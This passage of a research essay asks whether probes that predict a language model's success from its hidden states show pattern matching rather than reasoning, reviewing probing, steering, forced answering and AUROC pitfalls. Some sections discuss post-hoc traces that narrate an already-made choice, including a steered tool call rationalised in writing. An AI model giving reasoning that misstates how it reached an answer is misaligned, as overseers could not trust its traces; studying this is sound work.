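# Does early prediction of success show that language models pattern-match rather than reason?

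## What is predicted early, and what counts as reasoning

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Given a mathematics problem, a current model usually writes out some working before it states an answer, and this often raises its success rate. Yet the outcome is partly predictable before the model writes any working. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the internal activity of two models after each had read a problem but before it had written anything. The classifier predicted whether the model would answer correctly with 60% to 76.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) found that success becomes highly predictable after only a few tokens of working.

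The model may recognise a kind of problem it can handle, settle on a response, and then write its working as an explanation to go with it. Or the forecast may be like a teacher's forecast about a pupil, which can be quite accurate even if the pupil works through every step. Which reading is right depends on what exactly the classifier predicts and on what we count as reasoning.

### How a model writes an answer

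Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list using the tokens before it, so the numbers for "bat" lose their association with animals if "baseball" came earlier. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that Afzal and colleagues studied, each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

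A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, after which the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as sampling from a learned distribution. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, so the same problem produces the same text each time. At higher temperatures, two attempts at the same problem can differ, and one may succeed while the other fails.

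A chain of thought, or trace, is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Every token in a trace becomes input to all later passes through the model, so the trace can contribute to the computation. A single pass can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence because the model has a fixed number of layers. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) cites results showing that writing intermediate text extends this limit, since the model can write down a partial sum and use it in a later pass. These results don't establish that any particular trace is used this way.

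One way to find out when a model settles on an answer is forced answering, in which researchers cut its reasoning trace short and make it answer at once. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this at successive points in traces on multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability the model gave to each option. The commitment is the point after which the forced answer no longer changes. If it falls in the fifth of forty paragraphs, the last thirty-five did not change the answer, though the model may have used them to check it.

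### Reading hidden states, and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts one property. To build theirs, Afzal and colleagues ran each model on thousands of mathematics problems at temperature zero, had each final answer marked right or wrong, and stored the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer. For each set of problems they used 10,000 examples for training and another 1,000 for the test, with successes and failures in equal number. Their probe was a small neural network. A linear probe is simpler still. It multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a learned weight, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into a probability:

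*p* = σ(*w* · *h*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* until *p* is high for the successes and low for the failures. Only the score on fresh examples counts, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training set. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a linear probe tests whether hidden states represent some information, so even a good score does not show whether the model uses it.

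Steering addresses the question of use. Researchers add a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs and watch whether its behaviour changes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models that decide whether to call an external tool. They averaged the hidden states from cases where the model called a tool, subtracted the average from cases where it did not, and added a multiple of the difference, *v*, to new hidden states:

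*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α pushes the model toward a tool call, and a negative α pushes it away. In one example, a user asks to hear "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model replies that it cannot play the song. With steering, it writes in its trace that the tool does not play music, considers whether the user wants the song anyway, and concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100, which it then does. The trace reads like deliberation, although the steering pushed the model toward the call. Steering that strong may produce behaviour the model would never show unaided, so the example shows that narration can follow a choice, but not how often it does.

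### Scoring a prediction

Most studies of early prediction report AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is unhelpful. What it measures is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes it as a probability over such pairs:

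AUROC = Pr(success scores higher) + ½ Pr(tie)

Suppose a probe scores four attempts. A and B succeed, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4. C and D fail, with scores of 0.6 and 0.4. There are four ways to pair a success with a failure.

| Success | Failure | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | C (0.6) | 1 |
| A (0.9) | D (0.4) | 1 |
| B (0.4) | C (0.6) | 0 |
| B (0.4) | D (0.4) | ½ |

The credits add up to 2.5 out of 4, an AUROC of 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Accuracy can give a different impression of the same scores. If the probe predicts success whenever its score exceeds 0.5, it gets A and D right and B and C wrong, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

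The calculation allows the two attempts in a pair to be at different problems. If A is an attempt at an easy addition and C is an attempt at a hard proof, a predictor can rank that pair correctly by telling additions from proofs.

### Odds, answers and actions

People who hear of these results often say that the model "knows early". The phrase runs together three findings that support rather different conclusions.

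Afzal and colleagues trained a probe to estimate the model's odds of success. The training labels marked answers only as right or wrong and did not include the answers themselves. Such odds can be estimated before an answer exists. If a model gets 99% of three-digit additions right, anyone who knows that record can predict success on 348 + 275 without working out 623, and the prediction would be just as good if the model then added the columns one by one.

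Real data also show that success can be predicted from task difficulty alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many turns. A score based only on how hard each task is, with no access to the run being predicted, reached an AUROC of 0.945. Even difficulty is not always needed. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a predictor that treated every task as equally hard still reached 0.715, because some agents are better than others. Hidden states may hold much more than difficulty, but a forecast of success does not by itself show that they do.

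An answer probe is instead trained to predict which answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained these probes on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about a footballer is plausible. On most of the tasks, the probes scored above 0.9 before the trace began. This is much closer to what "knowing early" suggests, and it bears directly on post-hoc reasoning, which is writing a trace to support an answer the model had settled on before the trace began. It does not prove that the reasoning was post-hoc, because a probe may pick up a leaning that the trace could have overturned.

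On a yes-or-no question, someone with the answer key can convert a prediction of whether the model will be right into a prediction of its answer, because there are only two options. This doesn't work on an open-ended problem, because a prediction of error doesn't identify which wrong answer the model will give, and a prediction of success reveals the answer only to someone who already has it. Results on two-option tasks therefore can't be extended to mathematics without further evidence.

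Esakkiraja and colleagues used probes to predict a choice of action, namely whether a model would call a tool, and reached an AUROC above 0.9 before the first token of the trace. A model can make this choice before it has a solution. For example, it may choose to use a calculator for 4,817 × 936 when its hidden states don't encode the product.

### Pattern matching and reasoning

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, complain that studies often discuss pattern matching without defining it precisely, and they supply a definition. Picture a task with three input symbols. The first two fix a hidden value, and that value together with the third symbol fixes the output:

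*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃)

The learner is never given the hidden value. But it may learn to treat two different opening pairs as interchangeable if they give the same output whenever the third symbol is the same. After training on one pair with a new third symbol, it can then predict the output for the other pair with that symbol. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalising by such swaps, and "coverage" as the set of inputs that the swaps can reach from the training examples. When they trained small models on random functions with this structure, accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance.

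Their definition is about what a learner can extract from its examples, but early prediction raises a question about how a model gets from a problem to an answer. The formal definition does not separate pattern matching from reasoning in that sense. Inside the coverage, the successful models grouped pairs with the same hidden value into tight clusters of hidden states, which looks a good deal like computing an intermediate result. A simpler pair of definitions works better for this question. Pattern matching maps recognised features of a problem to a response learned from similar cases. Reasoning reaches the answer through intermediate results, each computed from earlier ones, so that changing one changes what follows.

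A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas could go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", because those words often appear together in its training text. It could also get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Keller and Eisenmann describe work that traced the route through Texas inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when it answered this question. Both routes produce "Austin", but replacing Texas with California inside the network should change the answer to "Sacramento" only if the model goes through the state.

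These definitions allow pattern matching to be part of reasoning. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper recalls that 7 × 4 is 28 rather than deriving it. That step is pattern matching, but the calculation is still reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios, and small changes of content led both groups to make mistakes. When the soup was on the stove and the stove was turned on, both reliably said that the soup gets warmer. When the soup was on the table instead, both often missed that it gets colder. Studdiford and Lupyan then disturbed selected neurons in the models and found that neurons sensitive to content did most to make the models' answers resemble people's. They conclude that everyday causal reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching. The scenarios call for only one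 or two quick judgements, so the result is better evidence about what single steps consist of than about whether a long calculation has steps. But it does weaken any argument that because a model matches patterns, it does not reason.

The steps need not appear in the text, either. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, asked models for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died, with no written working allowed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly all 128 times. Hardly anyone would look up that sum, 168, so the natural explanation is that the models retrieved 92 and 76 and added them internally. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses "implicit reasoning" for inference within the hidden activations and "explicit reasoning" for computation that the model verbalises.

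In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues estimate the length of task, in human time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate without a chain of thought. The estimate was about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and early indications put the newer GPT-6 Astra at around thirty. These estimates cover what models can do when forced to work without writing out their reasoning, not what they do when free to write.

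### Whether models infer at all

Philosophers have a more basic dispute. Floridi and colleagues hold that models generate text from learned associations, without inferring explanations. They argue that the output looks like inference because the people who wrote the training text were reasoning. Keller and Eisenmann object to sceptical arguments that rely on the simplicity of next-token prediction, on the grounds that evolution's objectives, survival and reproduction, are also simple but produced complex behaviour.

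In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) respond to Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argue that models do not think because thinking would require them to be rational, and they are not. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference, so a thinker can be irrational. But they hold that models, if they think at all, probably do so only by association. They base this view on how a model's transitions from one thought to the next can be changed. Further training weakens a link much as ringing a bell without giving food weakens a dog's response to the bell, whereas conversation, they argue, does not amount to changing the model's mind by reasons. Much of this argument depends on one's theory of inference. Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. Cameron Buckner holds that inference is a refined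 form of association, which blurs the contrast between the two that Gottlieb and colleagues rely on.

Experimenters don't have to settle what counts as reasoning to test whether replacing a network's representation of Texas with that of California changes the capital it outputs. The result is the same whether they call the step from Texas to Austin an inference or an association.

### Three accounts of the trace

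Suppose a model is given the problem 17 × 24 and writes 340, then 68, then 408 as its working before it answers. There are three accounts of what happens in cases like this, since the reasoning steps may be absent, internal or written.

In the account of recognition followed by narration, features of the problem directly trigger the model's response. The model writes the 340 and the 68 because worked solutions contain such lines, and the answer does not depend on them.

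Hidden reasoning means the network computes 340 and 68, or other intermediate results, in its hidden states. The trace may state these results accurately, state something else, or omit them. Changing the right hidden state would then change the answer, though changing the text might have little effect.

When a model reasons in writing, the text holds its intermediate results. The model writes 340 and reads it back in later passes, so if the 340 were replaced with 350, the model would go on to get 418.

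Wang similarly distinguishes reasoning in hidden states from reasoning in the visible text, and argues that current evidence favours hidden states as the default assumption. He adds a rival hypothesis, that extra computation explains most of the benefit whatever form it takes. In support, he cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the gain from a chain of thought on some tasks. If the model still computes intermediate results in such cases, they count as hidden reasoning, because the tokens allow additional passes regardless of their wording.

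A model can work differently on different problems, and even at different points in one trace. It may recall the answer to 7 × 8 but need to write out the steps for 4,817 × 936. It may also reason in writing until it commits to an answer, then write further steps that only explain that answer.

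## How early success can be predicted

Most of the evidence for early prediction comes from four studies, which read hidden states at different moments. In two of them, small models wrote out solutions to mathematics problems, and both studies cut every solution off at 512 tokens, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

### Before the first token

Afzal and colleagues drew their problems from Olympiad (competition problems), Cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises translated into English), and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra questions). Llama-3.1-8B solved only 22% of the Olympiad problems, so a classifier that always predicted failure would have been right 78% of the time if they had not used equal numbers of successes and failures.

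They trained a separate probe on each layer and compared the results with BERT, an older and much smaller text classifier. BERT read the problem and the prompt but nothing from inside the language model. Before the first token, it is therefore a question-only baseline, meaning a predictor that sees the problem but nothing of the model's attempt. These are the accuracies at that point, in percent:

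| Model and problems | BERT | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 7.3 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 66.2 | 69.1 | 2.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 3.0 |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 1.6 |

The probe scored highest in every comparison, but much of what it predicted could also be predicted from the text. On Llama's Olympiad problems, the probe scored 26.4 points better than a coin flip, and BERT scored 19.1 points better.

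Some of the probe's margins over BERT are very small. With 1,000 test problems, an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.6-point margin on Mistral's Cn-k12 answers could easily be luck. The comparison also favours the probe, because Afzal and colleagues picked its best layers by their scores on the test set. Chance usually raises the best of 33 scores, and BERT's results involved no such selection.

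The AQuA result has another problem. GPT-4o mini, a language model, graded the answers used for training, but people graded Llama's test answers and marked 563 of the 1,000 AQuA answers correct. Predicting success every time would have scored 56.3%, which is higher than BERT's score and within four points of the probe's.

Afzal and colleagues take the probe's advantage over BERT as a sign that Llama's hidden states contain information about intermediate calculations, which BERT cannot pick up from the wording. That is possible, but Llama is also much better than BERT at reading mathematics, so its hidden states may simply give a better idea of how hard a problem is. A stronger text-only classifier would have been a fairer comparison.

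If the probe were following a calculation, we would expect its accuracy to rise as the model wrote more. But on Llama's Olympiad problems, accuracy was 76.4% before the trace and 75.9% at the end, and on Cn-k12 it rose only from 69.1% to 70.9%. It rose more on AQuA, from 60% to 69.4% for Llama and from 64.7% to 80.2% for Mistral. Part of Mistral's rise occurred because Mistral often wrote that the question might be wrong when its result matched none of the options. Anyone reading the text could tell from this that Mistral had failed, and BERT's accuracy rose too.

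The scores at intermediate points are harder to interpret because the researchers cut each trace at percentages of its finished length. A cut at 10% falls after 20 tokens in a 200-token trace and after 51 in a 512-token one, so the position of the cut reveals how long the trace will be, which a classifier could use. The scores before the first token do not have this problem.

### Making the model answer early

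Llama's early hidden states were also more similar to its final ones on Olympiad and Cn-k12 than on AQuA. To check whether the early states might already contain the answer, Afzal and colleagues used forced answering. At several points in Llama's traces, they told the model to stop all computation and give the correct answer in two or three words if it already had one. Annotators then graded the answers to 100 problems from each collection.

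| Problems | Trace kept | Matched the eventual answer | Correct | Correct with no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 50% | 40 | 37 | 38 |
| AQuA | 70% | 48 | 37 | 38 |
| AQuA | 99% | 81 | 59 | 38 |
| Olympiad | 30% | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Olympiad | 50% | 28 | 22 | 19 |
| Olympiad | 99% | 57 | 33 | 19 |
| Cn-k12 | 30% | 37 | 32 | 24 |
| Cn-k12 | 50% | 42 | 33 | 24 |
| Cn-k12 | 99% | 88 | 47 | 24 |

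The Olympiad rows are the most informative because the probe did best on those problems, even before Llama had written anything. But when Llama was forced to answer 30% of the way through, only 21 of its 100 answers matched the one it went on to give. So in most cases the probe was not detecting an answer that the model could already state.

The figure of 21 probably understates how often Llama had settled on an answer. Even with 99% of the trace, only 57 forced answers matched, so the instruction itself must have disrupted the model, and some Olympiad answers may not fit into three words. But 21 is still well below 57, so these problems probably don't account for all of the early mismatches.

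Afzal and colleagues write that a partial trace did slightly better than no trace on AQuA and Cn-k12. Their counts support this only for Cn-k12, where Llama got 32 right with 30% of the trace and 24 right with none, and a difference of eight in a hundred could be chance. On AQuA, it got 37 right with half the trace and 38 with none. On Olympiad, the partial traces came out one below and three above the no-trace score. The AQuA baseline is also doubtful, because Llama got 38% right without a trace in this sample but only 9.2% on the full test set, which is worse than random guessing among five options.

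Of the Olympiad problems in the full test set that Llama solved with a trace, it solved only about 26% without one. For the full Cn-k12 test set, the share was about 35%. So on most of the problems where the probe should have predicted success, the model succeeded only when it could write out a trace.

### After four tokens

David let the model start writing before taking a measurement. The main model tested was Qwen3-8B, which is trained to reason at length, and the problems came from MATH, a collection that rates each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5. David took 750 easy problems from levels 1 and 2 and 750 hard ones from levels 4 and 5. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones.

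David pooled the final-layer hidden states of the four most recent tokens at each of ten points in a trace, from the 4th token to the 512th, and trained a linear probe on them. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76% after only four tokens.

David compared this with two simpler signals: the length of the text so far and the entropy of the next token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Together, they reached an AUROC of at most 0.59. The gap is large, but the baselines were weak. Length can't distinguish between traces that are all cut at the eighth token, and neither signal describes the problem.

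A predictor based only on whether each problem came from the easy or the hard group would have done far better. Predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would be right on 85.1% of the easy problems and 67.9% of the hard ones, or 76.5% overall, which is as good as the probe. The AUROC would be about 0.77.

The probe detected more than whether a problem was easy or hard. After four tokens, it scored 0.77 among easy problems alone and 0.72 among hard ones. But difficulty also varies within each group, so these scores do not show that the probe detected how a particular attempt was going.

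David found that the probe got worse at predicting success as the traces got longer, even though the model was closer to its answer. David attributes this to selection. Qwen finishes easy problems quickly, and finished traces drop out of the sample, which shrank from 1,500 traces at the fourth token to 566 at the 512th. Most of the remaining traces were attempts at hard problems, and most failed.

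Early on, many of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC consist of a success on an easy problem and a failure on a hard one, which are easy to rank. Later, few easy problems remain to form such pairs, so the score can fall even if the hidden states contain as much information as before. David found that the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant within each difficulty group, which supports this explanation. The late scores are also noisy because the test set, a fifth of the data, shrinks from about 300 traces at the first point to just over 110 at the last.

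### Running out of room

Both studies limited the model's output to 512 tokens. A trace cut off in the middle of a correct calculation has no final answer, so a grader will normally mark it wrong. "Failure" can therefore mean either that the model made a mistake or that it reached the limit before finishing.

In David's study, most failures may have been traces that reached the length limit. The reported success rates imply about 621 failures, and 566 traces were still running at the limit. If all of these counted as failures, they made up roughly nine in ten. Predicting success would then have been nearly the same as predicting whether Qwen would finish within the limit. The share is harder to estimate for Afzal and colleagues' study, because they report only average, minimum and maximum lengths. Llama's Olympiad traces averaged 402 tokens, so many probably reached the limit.

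*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much a token limit can change which answers are labeled correct. The study tested Ouro-RLTT, which runs each token through the same layers four times, on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct, and with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the readable answers did. The second figure leaves out unreadable answers, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the limit clearly caused a large share of the original failures.

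The effect of a higher token limit varies between models. Bulut gave two small models fresh attempts at MATH problems with increasing token limits, leaving out problems they could solve almost at once. Ministral-3 solved none of the remaining problems within 1,024 tokens and 79% within 8,192. Gemma-4 E4B solved between 10% and 12% at every limit.

Hidden states give some early indication of a response's length, which they would have to do for the limit to inflate a probe's score. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the total length of a response from the last hidden state of the prompt. Their models included the same versions of Llama and Mistral that Afzal and colleagues used. On MATH, the probe for Llama was off by 115 tokens on average, compared with 166 for always guessing the median length. For Mistral, the errors were 132 and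 175. These estimates are rough, but they would help to tell a solution that fits into 512 tokens from one that does not. The prompt's length and choice of words carry some of this information, accounting for about half of the probe's improvement over the median for Llama on GSM8K.

A probe trained on capped traces could therefore score well by picking up signs of a long solution. Neither Afzal and colleagues nor David rules this out. If this happened, the probe would be responding to how much work is left, which would count against the idea that the model already has its answer.

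The limit can't fully explain early prediction. On a set of synthetic logic questions, Kirin left out answers that never reached a readable conclusion and traces that had already stated an answer. A probe reading the first 48 tokens still reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. Difficulty could still explain the result here too. On a second set of questions, those token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did.

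### Questions answered without working

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a signal that predicts success in one subject also predicts it in another. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The prompts called for only an answer, so the models wrote no reasoning trace.

Their probe was about as simple as a probe can be. They took the hidden state at the end of each question and averaged these separately for questions that the model got right (*μ*₁) and wrong (*μ*₀). The difference, *w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀, is a direction that points from failure toward success. With *μ* as the midpoint between the two averages, the score of a new question is how far its hidden state *h* lies along that direction:

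score(*h*) = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

They found the direction using general trivia questions and then applied it unchanged to other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same questions using only a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the text. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
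| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, which both were trained on, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. A more flexible text classifier, built from decision trees, beat the probe for all six. A probe's success within one collection of questions is therefore weak evidence that it has found anything beyond the content of the question. These results also give reason to doubt the comparison with BERT, since a better text classifier might have matched the probe.

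The probe transferred to new kinds of questions better than the text classifiers did. The classifiers had learned which trivia questions a model tends to get right, which helped little with questions about cities and not at all with sums. The probe's direction in the hidden states carried over to both. It seems to track something like familiarity or confidence. Among one model's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. When models replied that they didn't know, the scores were usually among the lowest.

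The same direction was nearly useless for GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalise to mathematical reasoning, and suggest that factual recall and arithmetic may depend on different internal checks. But the direction worked well for sums such as 927 plus 855, so the distinction can't simply be between facts and numbers. GSM8K's word problems take several steps, and the models had to give the final number straight away. They got it right between 10.7% and 44.3% of the time.

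This doesn't conflict with the results of Afzal and colleagues or David, who trained their probes on mathematics and let the models write. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a direction on GSM8K itself, its accuracy was between 65% and 67%, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction, so the hidden states did contain some signal, but in a different direction. A single direction can also miss signal that is present. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 on a model reasoning at length, while a small neural network reached 0.76.

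### Checking answers along the way

Models trained to reason at length often reach an answer, write "wait", and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these repeated attempts to study predictions inside a trace. They split each trace wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt, so that each piece ended in an intermediate answer. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted and graded these answers. The researchers then trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each piece.

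For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of the larger model DeepSeek-R1, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on multiple-choice logic questions. Zhang and colleagues discarded the few traces that exceeded the 30,000-token limit, so unfinished traces did not count as failures.

These probes checked an answer the model had just written rather than forecasting one it had yet to write. To test forecasting, Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on hidden states from earlier paragraphs in each piece. On MATH, accuracy peaked at 79% near the intermediate answer. It was 14 points lower 10% of the way through the piece, 10 points lower at 50%, and 5 points lower at 95%. Accuracy rose most at the very beginning and the very end, and changed little in between.

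Accuracy makes these results look better than they are, because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers in the MATH training data were correct. If the test data were similar, always predicting "correct" would be almost as accurate as the probe at its peak and considerably more accurate than the probe at the 10% mark. AUROC is the better measure here, because the probe was trained to give extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which can lower its accuracy while making it more useful.

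The predictions may also have been less early than they seem. The test set had about seven pieces for each problem. By the start of the fourth piece, the model has already written three answers, and it may only be confirming one of them in its fourth attempt. Some of the apparent foresight could then come from a probe classifying an answer that the model had already written.

Zhang and colleagues used the probe's scores to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first intermediate answer whose estimated chance of being right passed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.85, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, against 88.6% for full traces. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of tokens without reducing accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was less accurate, reaching about 82.5% for a number of tokens at which using the probe gave 87.4%. So in many traces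 the model kept writing after it had an answer that was good enough to submit. These results don't show whether the model needed the part of the trace that led to that answer.

### What the studies have in common

In all four studies, hidden states predicted success better than chance well before the model had finished, and the result held for several families of models. The researchers interpret this result in fairly similar ways. Afzal and colleagues write of encoded calculations, David of internal self-assessment, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues of confidence, and Zhang and colleagues of self-verification. None of them concludes that the models are matching patterns. That conclusion would require further argument, as do some of the conclusions the researchers draw. For example, David writes that Qwen often recognises that it is on a failing path but has no way to correct itself. The probe's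 score does not show that Qwen uses this information.

Unlike the probes of Cox and colleagues, the main probes in these studies did not learn to predict which answer the model would give. The forced answers that Afzal and colleagues collected come closest to testing whether that answer can be predicted, and on the hardest problems these forced answers mostly differed from the final answer.

None of the four studies compared a successful attempt with a failed attempt at the same problem, either. Three ran the models at temperature zero, which yields only one attempt per problem, and Zhang and colleagues pooled intermediate answers from different problems. The probes may therefore have detected only differences between problems, not between attempts. Bulut's close reconstruction of David's experiment suggests this, because the early signal fell to chance when attempts at the same problem were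 compared.

Finally, none of the four studies tested whether changing a model's reasoning, such as by altering a hidden state or replacing a number in a trace, would change its answer.

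## The case that early prediction shows pattern recognition

The argument from early prediction to pattern recognition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. By the time a model has read the prompt, the outcome is largely fixed.
2. All that can have fixed it is one pass over the prompt.
3. One pass matches the prompt to patterns learned in training.
4. So the text that the model writes afterwards does not decide the outcome.

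"Fixed" must mean more than "determined" here. At temperature zero, the prompt determines everything a model will write, just as the keys pressed on a pocket calculator determine what it will display, but the calculator still has to do the sum. The argument holds only if the first pass has already done the work that decides the outcome, and the rest of the run only carries it out.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

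People who accept the argument can conclude that a model does not reason at all, or only that any reasoning it does happens outside the text it writes. A model that worked out 17 × 24 in its hidden states and then wrote irrelevant text would refute the first conclusion but fit the second, weaker one.

Wang holds the weak conclusion as a default, with an exception for tasks that force the answer to pass through written steps, for example because a separate program executes them. He would give up the default if experiments that held the amount of computation equal kept showing that changing the text affects answers more than changing hidden states does. He also considers a probe's score alone to be at most suggestive, so even he would not base the case on early prediction. Esakkiraja and colleagues reach a narrower version of the weak conclusion, which covers choices of action such as tool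 calls.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that intermediate text improves models' answers, but they argue that readers should not take it for reasoning. They think most of the evidence suggests that the prompt and this text together do not lead to the answer in any logical way.

Two papers defend the strong conclusion, but neither argues from early prediction. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, conclude from failures on unfamiliar problems that a chain of thought is a structured form of pattern matching and not logical inference. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues from theory that it is constrained imitation of reasoning found in the training data. The paper's definition of "true reasoning" is demanding and includes handling symbols independently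 of their surface form and applying principles to problems with a new structure. A model might fail that definition even if it carried out every step of a familiar calculation, computing each result from the one before.

### How much the prompt settles

In some measurements, the outcome appears settled almost as soon as the model starts writing. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe reading the hidden state from the first written step predicted success with an AUROC of 0.787, 98% of the AUROC a probe reached with the full trace.

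With an AUROC of 0.787, the probe still scores the failure higher in about one in five pairs of a success and a failure. The models also differed. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap between the probe's average scores for successes and failures was widest at the first step, at 0.41. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the gap started at 0.11 and grew to 0.38. Most of it appeared while the model was writing, which is evidence against the outcome being fixed at the start.

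A direct test is to keep the prompt the same and change the first words of the response. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) did this with base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, half of Olmo-3-7B's correct answers began with a token made up of a full stop and two line breaks, compared with 14% of its wrong answers. The researchers then supplied the first two tokens and let the model write the rest. Its success rate rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. For Qwen3-14B, the factor was 1.1 to 3 on the four mathematical sets.

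The prompt and the model's weights had not changed, so the prompt alone had not determined these outcomes. A defender of the argument could reply that the outcome is determined a few tokens later, when the opening selects a kind of text and the rest follows. This fits pattern recognition quite well, because a full stop and two line breaks contain no part of a solution. The effect may be smaller in models whose later training has taught them how to begin.

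Kambhampati and colleagues have a speculative account of how text could help without stating any steps. They suggest treating it as an addition to the prompt, *A*, that makes the model more likely to solve a task *T*:

Pr(solves *T* given *T* + *A*) > Pr(solves *T* given *T* alone)

The addition need not mean anything to a reader, and the two-token cue is a very clear example. If such an addition raises the success rate, the text partly affects whether the model succeeds, even if it contains no reasoning.

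The answer may also be missing after the first pass. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) probed a model just before it wrote out its reasoning on word problems, and the probes recovered the final answer with accuracy close to chance. The study attributes the computation to the written reasoning.

### What a pure pattern matcher would do

The best support for the argument is Chang and colleagues' formal account of pattern matching, which implies that a pattern matcher's success is predictable.

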